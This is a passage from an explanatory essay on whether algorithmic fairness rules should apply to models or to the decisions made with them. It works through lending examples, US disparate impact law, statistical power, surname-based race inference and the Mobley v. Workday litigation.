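# Should fairness rules apply to AI models or to the decisions made with them?

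## From training data to decision: where a fairness rule can apply

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions about people affect different social groups, and how to prevent unjust differences in those effects. Banks use statistical models to predict who will repay a loan, employers use them to rank job applicants, and some American courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Anti-discrimination law mostly applies after a decision, when an agency or a court examines whether it was lawful to refuse someone a job or a loan. Some researchers want fairness rules that apply earlier, to the model itself. Others hold that a model is neither fair nor unfair until somebody uses it to make decisions.

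The dispute depends on the difference between model outputs and decision outcomes, which are easy to confuse. A *model output* is the score, ranking or recommendation that a model produces about a person, before anyone acts on it. A *decision outcome* is what happens to the person, such as a loan refused or a job offered. A *model-level rule* places a fairness requirement on a model's outputs or training. A *decision-level rule* applies the requirement to decision outcomes, and authorities usually enforce it after the decision is made.

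Lending is a good place to study the difference because lenders have worked on algorithmic fairness for so long. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes the compliance programmes of US financial institutions as probably the longest-running example of this work in practice.

### One loan application, stage by stage

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan to buy a van. Before she applied, the bank collected records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and repayments. These records are the training data, and they reflect the bank's past lending decisions. If the bank used to turn away good borrowers from one part of town, the records contain few of those borrowers. A training algorithm searches the data for a formula that predicts repayment from the other facts, and this formula is the trained model. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) call everything up to this point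 the training phase and everything after it, when the bank applies the model to new people, the deployment phase.

Her application arrives and the model turns it into a score, say from 0 to 100, with higher scores for people likelier to repay. Nothing has happened to her yet. The bank still needs a cut-off, and the prediction alone can't supply one. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, work out where a profit-seeking bank would put it. Let p be the probability that she repays, α the bank's profit if she does, β its loss if she defaults, and γ what the bank could earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending to her earns pα − (1 − p)β on average, and the bank should lend when that exceeds γ, which rearranges to:

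p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

Suppose a bank earns $100 if a loan is repaid, loses $400 if the borrower defaults, and could earn $20 by using the money elsewhere. It approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 420/500, or 84%. If it raises its interest rate so that the profit becomes $150, the threshold falls to 420/550, or about 76%. The bank would then approve an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying whom it would have refused at the old rate, even though it uses the same model.

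A loan officer may then review the file and overrule the cut-off in either direction. The bank then approves or rejects the application, and approved borrowers repay or default over the following years. The bank has repayment records only for these borrowers, and those records become training data for its next model.

| Stage | What a fairness rule could require there | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
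| Training data | Leave out an input such as race; include enough records from every group | Model-level |
| Trained model | Meet a fairness condition during training; pass a test before release | Model-level |
| Score | Keep the gap between groups' scores within a limit | Model-level |
| Cut-off | Keep the gap between the shares that clear it within a limit | Either |
| Human review | Overrule the cut-off equally often for similar applicants in each group | Decision-level |
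| Decision | Keep the gap between approval rates within a limit | Decision-level |
| Repayment | Compare default rates among approved borrowers in each group | Decision-level |

The cut-off is part of the model's output if a software company sells the bank a product that returns "approve" or "refuse", but part of the decision if the bank's managers pick it every quarter. This affects who has to obey the rule because, as Scantamburlo and colleagues observe, the people who build a model and the people who decide with it often sit in different departments or companies. Researchers can measure disparities in both the model's output and the decisions. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess calculated them for the credit score and for the yes-or-no approvals based on it.

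### Two thousand applicants

Now let a lender score 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and over | 300 | 200 |
| 60 to 79 | 300 | 340 |
| 40 to 59 | 250 | 300 |
| Under 40 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable result. The *adverse impact ratio* is the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the favoured group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. If the lender approves everyone who scores 60 or more, it approves 600 people from A and 540 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 54%, and the ratio is 0.90. With a cut-off of 80, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio falls to 0.67. With a cut-off of 40, the rates are 85% and 84%, and the ratio is 0.99.

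The table does not show who would repay. A ratio can't show whether the shortage of B applicants at the top reflects a real difference in their finances, a defect in the model, or records that the lender's past refusals distorted.

### How US law came to look at results

US law forbids discrimination based on certain characteristics, such as race or sex. People who share one of these characteristics are a *protected group*. The law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of such a characteristic. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

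Xiang and Raji (2019) argue in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that computer scientists borrowed the terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" from law but changed their meanings. Machine-learning papers often equate disparate treatment with giving the model the protected characteristic as an input, and disparate impact with any difference in outcomes between groups. In court, disparate treatment depends on discriminatory intent, which an algorithm cannot have by itself. A difference in outcomes is only the first step of a disparate impact case. The defendant can then justify the practice on nondiscriminatory grounds, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same business goals. So a ratio of 0.67 does not establish a violation and at most obliges the lender to justify its practice.

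The law's focus on results goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), in which Black employees challenged the company's requirement of a high school diploma or a pass on intelligence tests for certain jobs at a power plant. The company had not intended either requirement to measure the ability to learn a particular job. The Court sided with the employees. Its opinion, which Teaching American History reprints as *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show business necessity. The Court added that the Act doesn't guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications. A requirement that produced unequal results was therefore lawful only if it was related to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital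 Age*, Burrows (2026) asks whether automated résumé screening tools measure what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, warns that these tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

In 1978 federal agencies adopted a guideline that was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2024 (EEOC, 2024). It generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. Even a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual.

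The guideline covers hiring and promotion, not loans, but the same arithmetic can be applied to them. In the running example, the cut-off of 80 fails at 0.67 and the cut-off of 60 passes at 0.90. An agency could still object to the cut-off of 60 if it thought the gap of six percentage points mattered in practice, because with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred tries.

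The 1978 guideline also addresses whether to judge a test or the decisions made with it. Agencies look first at the result of the whole selection process, the "bottom line", and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't ask the employer to examine the separate parts. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 80 or above, and its loan officers also approve some applicants who score 60 to 79: 100 of the 300 from A and 140 of the 340 from B. Total approvals are then 400 and 340, and the ratio is 0.85. An agency following the bottom-line approach would normally leave the score alone, even though the cut-off of 80 by itself gave a ratio of 0.67. A rule applied to the model could flag that disparity. The guideline makes exceptions, including for requirements that courts have already found unrelated to similar jobs. The approach also covers only what agencies choose to pursue, so following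 it doesn't guarantee safety in court.

Not everyone reads this history as showing that the law judges decisions by their results. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), the law professor Thomas Nachbar argues that disparate outcomes as such are generally irrelevant in law, and that virtually every anti-discrimination regime examines the purpose behind a decision. That is hard to square with *Griggs*, where the employees won without proof of a discriminatory motive, but Nachbar is right that an unequal outcome doesn't settle a case. Federal agencies are now moving away from judging decisions by their results. The consumer finance regulator's 2026 rule removed the "effects test" that its credit regulation had contained since 1977, as the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. The EEOC has sent a plan to rescind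 the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### What "process" means

People who want rules on models often say they want to regulate the "process", a word that engineers, regulators and lawyers understand differently.

Engineers use *in-processing* to mean changing the training algorithm so that the model meets a fairness condition. Scantamburlo and colleagues contrast it with pre-processing, which changes the training data, and post-processing, which changes the decision rule but not the model, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off.

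An *in-process mechanism* is any requirement or check that applies while a firm is developing a model. The term is much broader than in-processing. It covers in-processing, a search among candidate models for the one with the smallest disparity, and an examiner's visit before release. A regulator could require the visit without taking a position on the training algorithm.

Xiang and Raji explain that procedural justice, as lawyers use the term, seeks just outcomes through repeated procedures and close scrutiny of the institutions that guide decision-makers. It covers such matters as whether a refused applicant can contest the decision and whether the firm checked its system with due care, and has little to do with the inside of a model. A bank could train its model under a strict fairness constraint and still leave refused applicants with nobody to appeal to.

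Xiang and Raji complain that computer scientists have narrowed "procedural fairness" to the question of which input features lead to a model's prediction. The simplest rule about input features is "fairness through unawareness", under which the model never receives the protected characteristic. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) give the standard objection in *The Long Arc of Fairness*. Neighbourhood, education and medical history all correlate with race or sex, so a model that uses them may discriminate as much as one that has the characteristic itself. The lender in the running example could have withheld group membership from its model and still got the results in that table.

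### The argument for a rule on the model

The case for model-level rules, much of which comes from Gillis and colleagues, runs as follows:

1. Decision outcomes reveal discrimination poorly, and they reveal it late.
2. A firm or a regulator can test a model before anyone uses it.
3. The model's developer controls its design.
4. So the fairness rule should bind at the model.

Outcomes come too late, as stated in premise 1, because they exist only after people have been denied loans. They are also poor evidence, partly because approval figures depend on who happened to apply as well as on what the lender did.

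Premise 2 rests on a real difference between models and people. Nobody can fully write down how a loan officer will judge next year's applicants, so a regulator overseeing human discretion must either impose crude restrictions in advance or inspect the results afterwards. Gillis and colleagues point out that a trained model is a mathematical object that anyone with access can test under controlled conditions. The lender could run its 2,000 files through the model a hundred times without refusing anyone a loan.

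Gillis and colleagues illustrate premise 3 with a regulator that wants to limit risky lending. The lender controls its algorithm but not who applies or whether the economy worsens, so a penalty based on defaults may punish it for bad luck. The same problem arises with fairness measures. If the cut-off stays at 60 and 500 more people from group B apply, all scoring below 60, B's selection rate falls from 54% to 36% and the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.60, though the lender has changed nothing. The 1978 guideline allows for something close to this with its exception for unusual applicant pools.

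Even with these premises, the conclusion follows only if a rule should apply to what the regulated party controls, at the earliest point where someone can check it. That principle is reasonable, but it also supports rules on decisions, because the lender controls the cut-off and the loan officers, and a rule on the developer's model constrains neither. Examining the model also has less of an advantage when the training data closely resemble the people who later apply. Gillis and colleagues expect outcomes in that case to reflect the developer's choices fairly well, which would make outcomes less noisy evidence than premise 1 suggests. The premises also give no reason to abolish decision-level rules, so it is much easier to defend adding rules on the model than replacing decision-level rules with them.

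Scantamburlo and colleagues take the opposing view that only the whole system, the score together with the rule for using it, can be fair or unfair, because a prediction affects no one until someone acts on it. A bank can make a fair system unfair by moving its cut-off, without changing the model.

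## Detecting discrimination from decisions

Suppose the bank turns down the woman who wanted to buy a van, and she belongs to group B. A decision-level rule helps her only if somebody can work back from refusals like hers to an unlawful practice. In a US disparate impact case, that takes six steps:

1. Someone suspects that the refusals are unfair.
2. They obtain records of how the lender treated other applicants.
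3. They show from the records that the lender approves one group less often.
4. They tie that disparity to a particular practice, such as the use of a score.
5. The lender justifies the practice, and they answer the justification.
6. They propose an alternative that would serve the lender about as well with a smaller disparity.

For *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) searched legal databases and the wider web for US lawsuits, settlements and complaints to regulators that alleged discrimination by a real algorithm. They found 15, but don't claim to have found them all, because American court and agency records are too scattered. Fifteen is still a small number for a country where models screen tenants, borrowers and job applicants every day. It may be small because these cases are hard to bring,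 though it could also be small because there is little discrimination to find. Several of the 15 ended in settlements, without a ruling on whether the statistics would have proved the case.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that people disadvantaged by an automated system may never realise it. People usually detect unfair treatment by making comparisons, such as seeing which colleagues get promoted or checking prices in another shop. They also notice prejudice in the person making the decision. An applicant scored by a model sees neither the other applicants nor a decision-maker's attitude, and people cannot notice a job advertisement that a website never showed them.

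Wachter and colleagues contrast ranking models with an employer that hires only people taller than 1.80 metres, an example inspired by a German case about an airline's minimum height for pilots. Everyone knows the employer's rule, and anyone can look up the heights of men and women to see that it excludes more women. An applicant ranked by a model doesn't know the rule, which other people the model grouped her with, or how it treated them. The model may also rely on a stand-in for race or sex that no human would think to check. People may therefore notice discrimination less often even if firms discriminate as much as before.

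European Union law makes this worse because a claim requires a comparison. According to Wachter and colleagues, a claimant must show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the treatment of others in a similar situation. A claimant who can't see those others has trouble identifying them. The accused has to justify the practice only after the claimant has shown all three elements.

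This argument is based on how the systems work, and Wachter and colleagues don't measure how many victims fail to notice discrimination. It also somewhat overstates how easily people could detect discrimination by human decision-makers, since bank managers never showed refused applicants the other files either. But Chien and colleagues support the argument with their report that firms sometimes don't disclose that an algorithm was involved at all. Discrimination is easier to detect when the rule is crude, because anyone who learns of the rule hardly needs statistics to recognize it as discriminatory. For example, the EEOC alleged that recruiting software at iTutor, a tutoring company, rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

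### Getting the records

A regulator can demand the lender's files, and a plaintiff can ask a court to order their release. But Chien and colleagues found that companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they documented their systems badly or because they are withholding something. An investigator who gets only some years of data may reach a different conclusion from one who gets every year.

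Even complete files may not show who belongs to which group, which is essential to a discrimination case. US credit rules bar lenders from considering protected characteristics, so many lenders never record them. A lawsuit alleged that the insurer Allstate's credit-scoring algorithm led it to overcharge minority customers. When the parties settled in 2007, Allstate had no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could send notice to the people the settlement might cover.

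### How many applicants it takes

Suppose the challenger gets the records and knows every applicant's group. Suppose also that the lender's true selection rates are 30% for group A and 20% for group B, as with the cut-off of 80 in the running example. The true rates are those the lender's practice would produce over a very long run of similar applicants. In a short run, chance can hide a real gap or create one where none exists.

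The *power* of a statistical test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers commonly ask for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means that the test would raise a false alarm one time in twenty if there were no gap. For two groups of equal size, the number of applicants needed in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level (counting gaps in either direction), and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The squared term is about 7.85. With rates of 0.30 and 0.20, n is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 per group.

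The formula assumes that one applicant's result doesn't affect another's and that the challenger tests a single gap chosen in advance. It also doesn't adjust for income or debt. A challenger who has to adjust for those will usually need more people, because the groups' finances differ and it takes more data to separate the effect of group membership from the effect of finances.

Many lenders and most employers don't have 290 applicants from each group for the same product or job. With 50 per group, the typical result is 15 approvals in one group and 10 in the other, and the test detects the gap only about 21% of the time. To detect a smaller gap, such as approval rates of 30% and 25%, the challenger needs about 1,250 people per group.

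In small samples, the four-fifths guideline often flags lenders that treat both groups alike. It doesn't account for sample size, so 10 approvals against 15 in equal-sized groups gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 however many people applied. If a lender truly approves 25% of both groups and 50 people from each apply, chance alone will push B's rate below four-fifths of A's about one time in four. A challenger with data on few applicants can therefore use a significance test, which misses most real gaps of this size, or the four-fifths ratio, which often flags gaps that are due to chance.

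### Guessing who belongs to which group

When the records don't include race, investigators often infer it. The usual method in US cases is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census figures to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. In their settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements, the US Department of Justice and Meta agreed that Meta would use a "privacy-enhanced version" of BISG to measure who sees the advertisements (quoted in Chien and colleagues).

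In an invented example simplified to two groups, 60% of people in the country with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood contains 1 in every 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in every 10,000 of its Black residents. BISG multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%. This multiplication is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

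An investigator who labels everyone with these odds as Black will mislabel 27% of them. Errors are most common where different groups share surnames and neighbourhoods. Surname and address are almost useless for inferring disability, age or sex, so BISG doesn't help in cases about those.

Suppose the two groups are the same size and the labels are wrong for a random 20% of each. The people labelled A are then 80% from A and 20% from B, so their selection rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%. The rate for people labelled B is 22%. The observed gap is therefore 6 points instead of 10, and by the formula, detecting it requires about 815 people per group. The table gives the chance of detecting the gap at various sample sizes.

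| Applicants per group | Correct labels | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 11% |
| 100 | 38% | 17% |
| 300 | 81% | 40% |
| 500 | 96% | 59% |
| 800 | Over 99% | 79% |

Collecting more data increases statistical power but does not correct the estimated size of the gap. However many people the investigator includes, the adverse impact ratio will settle at 0.79 instead of 0.67. If 25% of the labels were wrong, it would settle at 0.82, and the lender would pass the four-fifths test.

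Wrong labels hide much more of the gap when the minority is small. If B makes up only a tenth of applicants and 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, most of the people labelled B belong to A, and the visible gap drops to under 3 points.

All this assumes that errors are random, but BISG's errors depend on where people live. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants from B live in mostly A neighbourhoods, have higher incomes, and get approved 40% of the time. The other 800 get approved 15% of the time, which keeps B's overall rate at 20%. If the method labels those 200 as A, the approval rate is 15% for people labelled B and nearly 32% for people labelled A, so the gap looks like 17 points when it is really 10. BISG can therefore exaggerate a disparity or hide one, so lenders and plaintiffs can both fairly object to it. Researchers have found ways to bound the error, but Chien and colleagues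 think that the variation in BISG's accuracy across places and groups remains a serious shortcoming.

### Tying the gap to a practice

In the federal courts of the western states, a plaintiff must show a disparity, identify the specific practice at issue, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Approval rates are poor evidence of which practice caused a disparity because they combine the effects of every earlier step. Suppose two lenders each approve 30% of group A applicants and 20% of group B applicants. At the first lender, the model clears 30% of A and 20% of B, and the loan officers approve everyone it clears. At the second, the model clears 40% of each group, and the officers then approve three-quarters of the cleared A applicants and half of the cleared B applicants. The lenders' approval rates are identical, but a better model would fix the disparity only at the first. Changes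 in who applies make the cause even harder to identify, as in the running example.

Discrimination is even harder to detect when one model feeds another. Chien and colleagues call this "cascading algorithmic bias" and illustrate it with a suit by Massachusetts renters against SafeRent, whose software scores prospective tenants for landlords. The score used applicants' credit scores, which the plaintiffs argued tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants and people with housing vouchers. They also argued that the software did not account for the monthly rent that a voucher guarantees the landlord. One could blame the credit score, SafeRent's formula, or the landlords who relied on it. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screens voucher holders, so the blame was never apportioned in court.

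### Answering the justification

Lenders can answer most complaints by saying that the refused applicants were worse risks. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card in 2021 after customers complained that the bank behind it discriminated against women. For every complaint, the bank could point to ordinary factors such as income, debts and missed payments. The regulator then ran a regression, a statistical comparison of applicants with similar finances, and found no unlawful discrimination. The outcome-based method worked as intended here, partly because the lending decisions were fairly simple and the regulator could require the bank to provide the data.

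Often no one can check whether the group B applicants the bank refused really were worse risks, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. In the running example, a lender with a cut-off of 80 learns whether the 500 people it approves repay, but not whether the other 1,500 would have.

Default rates among borrowers can be a misleading test of whether a bank discriminates. Holding group B to a stricter standard lowers the default rate among its borrowers, but that rate can still be higher than group A's if a larger share of B's applicants are risky. Suppose every creditworthy applicant has either a 95% or an 85% chance of repaying. Group A has 200 safer applicants and 100 riskier ones, and the bank approves them all. On average, 8.3% default. Group B has 50 safer applicants and 150 riskier ones, and the bank approves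 all the safer ones but only 50 of the riskier. On average, 10% of those 100 borrowers default. The bank has refused 100 people from B who were exactly as creditworthy as people it accepted from A, yet comparing default rates would suggest that it was lenient towards B.

A bank could get better evidence of discrimination by approving a few loan applicants at random and seeing whether they repay. An economist could use chance variation, such as which loan officer got the file. Chien and colleagues consider economists' quasi-experimental methods often infeasible with the data investigators have.

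If the justification holds up, the challenger can still propose an alternative. Homeowners who sued State Farm in 2022, alleging that its algorithms subjected Black policyholders' claims to extra scrutiny, asked in their complaint whether an equally valid method would reduce the disparity. Answering that question requires the company's data and a search through possible models, and Chien and colleagues say the field lacks an efficient way to do that search. Allstate, however, agreed in its settlement to adopt a new pricing algorithm, while denying the claims.

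### Where decisions do reveal a lot

Nearly all of these failures come from sparse or missing records, but some industries have detailed ones. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US mortgage lenders to report data on their lending. In November 2022 the regulator of credit unions published research on racial and ethnic disparities using two years of these data. Mortgage applicants cited that research when they brought a class action against Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023. None of them had to infer a problem from a single refusal, and a large lender has enough applicants that sampling error is a minor concern. However, the public mortgage data omit credit scores, so it is easier to find a disparity in them than to explain it.

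Hiring has no equivalent, but one software vendor may serve thousands of employers, and a plaintiff who sues the vendor can pool their applicants. *Mobley v. Workday* takes this approach. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and been rejected every time. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that some rejections arrived within hours, which made the plaintiffs suspect that no person had reviewed the applications. The speed of automated rejection can therefore be a clue in itself, which partly answers Wachter and colleagues, although it took a very persistent applicant to notice it.

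The judge in Mobley's suit against Workday dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim continue. The EEOC had backed Mobley at that stage, citing guidance on AI in hiring that the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) offers the best reply yet to the problem of small samples and mixed causes. The court held that whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants is a single question with the same answer for all of them, even if some employers relied on its recommendations more than others. These differences don't defeat the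 case as long as statistics can show the system's net effect. The court applied a low standard at this stage, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible, and invited Workday to return with evidence later.

The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, a rate of about 8%. At that rate, 1.1 million applications per group would be enough to detect a gap of a tenth of a percentage point. This assumes that applications are independent, although one person may send hundreds, and many of the 356 million never went through an AI feature. Even with these limitations, the sample is large enough to test for a gap.

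The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have won several legal arguments this year, but they lack the data to support their claims. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists rulings in June and July 2026 that kept their California claims alive and refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. But a magistrate judge had ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday need not produce its customers' applicant data, because its contracts give ownership of the data to the employers (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The same order shielded the results of Workday's own bias tests.

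The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes, alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group, which over 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of those people there is no evidence its AI scored them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 the court had expected graduation years to serve as a rough substitute for age. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

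One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks because it relies on statements from people who joined a lawsuit over being rejected, not from a random sample of applicants. The company points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who sued over rejections would report them from both groups of employers whether or not the tool discriminated. A fair comparison would need the acceptance rates of older and younger applicants in each group, which the plaintiffs don't have.

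Workday also calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Scantamburlo and colleagues take a similar position, that a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. The court has so far taken a different view. To belong to the group bringing the age claim, an applicant must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, that the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and that the employer received the result or the system rejected them automatically. Applicants who want the court to stop the practice needn't show that they were qualified or would have got the job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Those who want money may have to show more. Mobley sued over rejections, but the injury in the age claim is therefore largely a model output. But the court said that if the software only applied criteria that the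 employer chose, Workday would be no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet.

### What a test of the model would still lack

Testing the model directly avoids some of the problems that make decisions poor evidence of discrimination. Nobody has to notice discrimination before a test can be run, and the tester can hold the pool of applicants fixed and exclude the loan officers' judgment.

Selective labels affect only some tests. A tester can compare the groups' scores without knowing who repaid. But testing whether the scores predict repayment equally well for both groups requires repayment records, which are missing for applicants who were denied loans.

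Sampling error also remains, but testers may need a smaller sample if they compare the groups' average scores instead of their approval rates. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width and one cut-off yields selection rates of 30% and 20%, comparing average scores takes about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while comparing approval rates takes about 290. Scores provide more information because they show how far each person was from the cut-off. This advantage disappears if the groups differ only near the top of the scale, because such a difference barely changes the averages.

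Access is no easier for an outsider. Workday tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covers the testing data because Workday's lawyers curated them. PYMNTS reports that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, so the plaintiffs may be able to repeat some of the testing. Whether a regulator could get more access than a plaintiff depends on its legal powers.

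Missing group data is as much a problem for testing a model as it is for a lawsuit. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Mobley asked for the group membership of the people in the data that Workday used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in a discovery order. A tester in that position can infer the group labels, but this brings back all the errors of BISG. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, comparing average scores requires about 440 people per group instead of 160, the same near-tripling as before. Or the tester can recruit volunteers who state their race, age and sex, and hope that they resemble real applicants. A rule that applies to models therefore has to specify where the group labels will come from.

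## Choosing which stage to regulate and when to check

Anyone who writes a fairness rule for models must decide which stage of a model's life the rule is about and at which stage someone will check that firms obey it. Gillis and colleagues call the first choice *rule timing* and the second *scrutiny timing*, and treat them as separate. They distinguish three stages, which are *ex-ante* (before training), *ex-interim* (after training but before deployment) and *ex-post* (after deployment).

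Suppose a regulator bans race as an input to lending models. This is an ex-ante rule, because a bank can obey it before seeing any data. The regulator could check compliance before the bank starts training, just before release, or years later when approval rates look suspicious. A check can't come before the stage the rule is about, since nobody can examine a model before it exists, which leaves six combinations of stage and checking time.

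| Rule timing | Scrutiny timing | Fairness example |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante | Ex-ante | To get a licence to build a model, a lender must show that its planned inputs exclude race |
| Ex-ante | Ex-interim | An examiner goes through the finished model's inputs, looking for race |
| Ex-ante | Ex-post | An agency sees a large racial gap in approvals and investigates whether the lender used race |
| Ex-interim | Ex-interim | Before using a model, a lender must run it on test applicants and show that the gap between groups' scores is within a limit |
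| Ex-interim | Ex-post | An agency sees that few women get loans and asks whether the lender had good reason to choose this model when it trained it |
| Ex-post | Ex-post | An agency fines a lender if one group's approval rate falls below four-fifths of another's |

Gillis and colleagues point out that US disparate impact law often works as an ex-post check of an ex-interim rule, even though it looks like a rule about decisions. A disparity in the firm's decisions triggers the case, but the firm must justify the policy it chose earlier. A lender with an unjustifiable model therefore escapes liability if the model happens to produce no disparity among its applicants.

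A rule at any stage can require a result or only a process. A regulator could require a lender to keep the gap in average scores below five points, or only to measure the gap and record why it was acceptable. A lender with a gap of 20 points would break the first rule but could comply with the second.

The stages can also overlap. A bank that tries a new model on 200 real applicants is still testing it, but is also using it to decide who gets a loan.

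### What an examiner can learn from a trained model

Gillis and colleagues favour ex-interim rules because bans on inputs are too rigid and penalties for outcomes are too blunt. A regulator that bans an input has to do so without knowing what the training data will look like, and the ban can backfire. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a college whose applicants need letters from teachers, some of whom are biased against one race. A model can learn that students from that group do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it, but only if applicants' race is one of its inputs. Penalties for outcomes can punish a lender for bad luck. With an ex-interim rule, the regulator can take the data into account and still judge only what the lender controls.

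When people make the decisions, there is usually nothing to examine at this stage. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms. The *trainer* takes past data and produces the *screener*, which takes an applicant's details and returns a prediction. A hiring manager also has some way of screening people, and something in the manager's past produced it, but the manager can't hand over either. Asking a manager "would you have hired her if she were a man?" doesn't get a reliable answer, because people lie about their motives and often don't know them. Statistics often can't settle the question either, because most employers hire too few people.

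An examiner with access to a screener can change one fact about an applicant and run it again. Reading the code isn't enough, because in general the only way to find out what an algorithm will do is to run it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that any discrimination the model introduces must come from the choice of outcome to predict, the choice of inputs, or the training procedure, including the choice of training data. An examiner can check each of these:

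- **Outcome.** A police force that trains its model to predict arrests will hire different people from one that predicts rapport with the community. If a firm says it chose attendance because it values attendance most, the examiner can look for attendance in years of its performance reviews.
- **Inputs.** A firm that records which high school applicants attended, but not how well they did there, will underrate good students from poor schools. The examiner can compare its inputs with those of similar firms.
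- **Training procedure.** The examiner can train another model on the same data. If it is much more accurate, the firm may have weakened its own model to hurt one group. The examiner can also invent data in which Black applicants are the more productive workers and see whether the trainer still produces a screener that favours white ones.

Retraining would catch a firm that sabotaged its model, but not one that chose the more discriminatory of two equally accurate models. All these checks work only if the firm has kept the training data, the trainer and the screener. Kleinberg and colleagues note that firms may not keep them, especially in web search and online advertising, where the system retrains constantly. They want the law to require firms to store them, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their argument covers only the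 model's part in a decision. If a loan officer overrules the score, the records can show when that happened but not the officer's reasons.

Three of the same researchers later argued in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) that private firms should have to disclose their algorithms but should face no other restriction on how they train them. In their analysis, someone who cares about equity would train the same model as someone who doesn't, but would act on that concern when deciding how to use the predictions. The model would be the same because even biased data contain useful information. This supports addressing fairness in the decision, but also giving regulators the right to inspect the model.

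### A lender and a regulator

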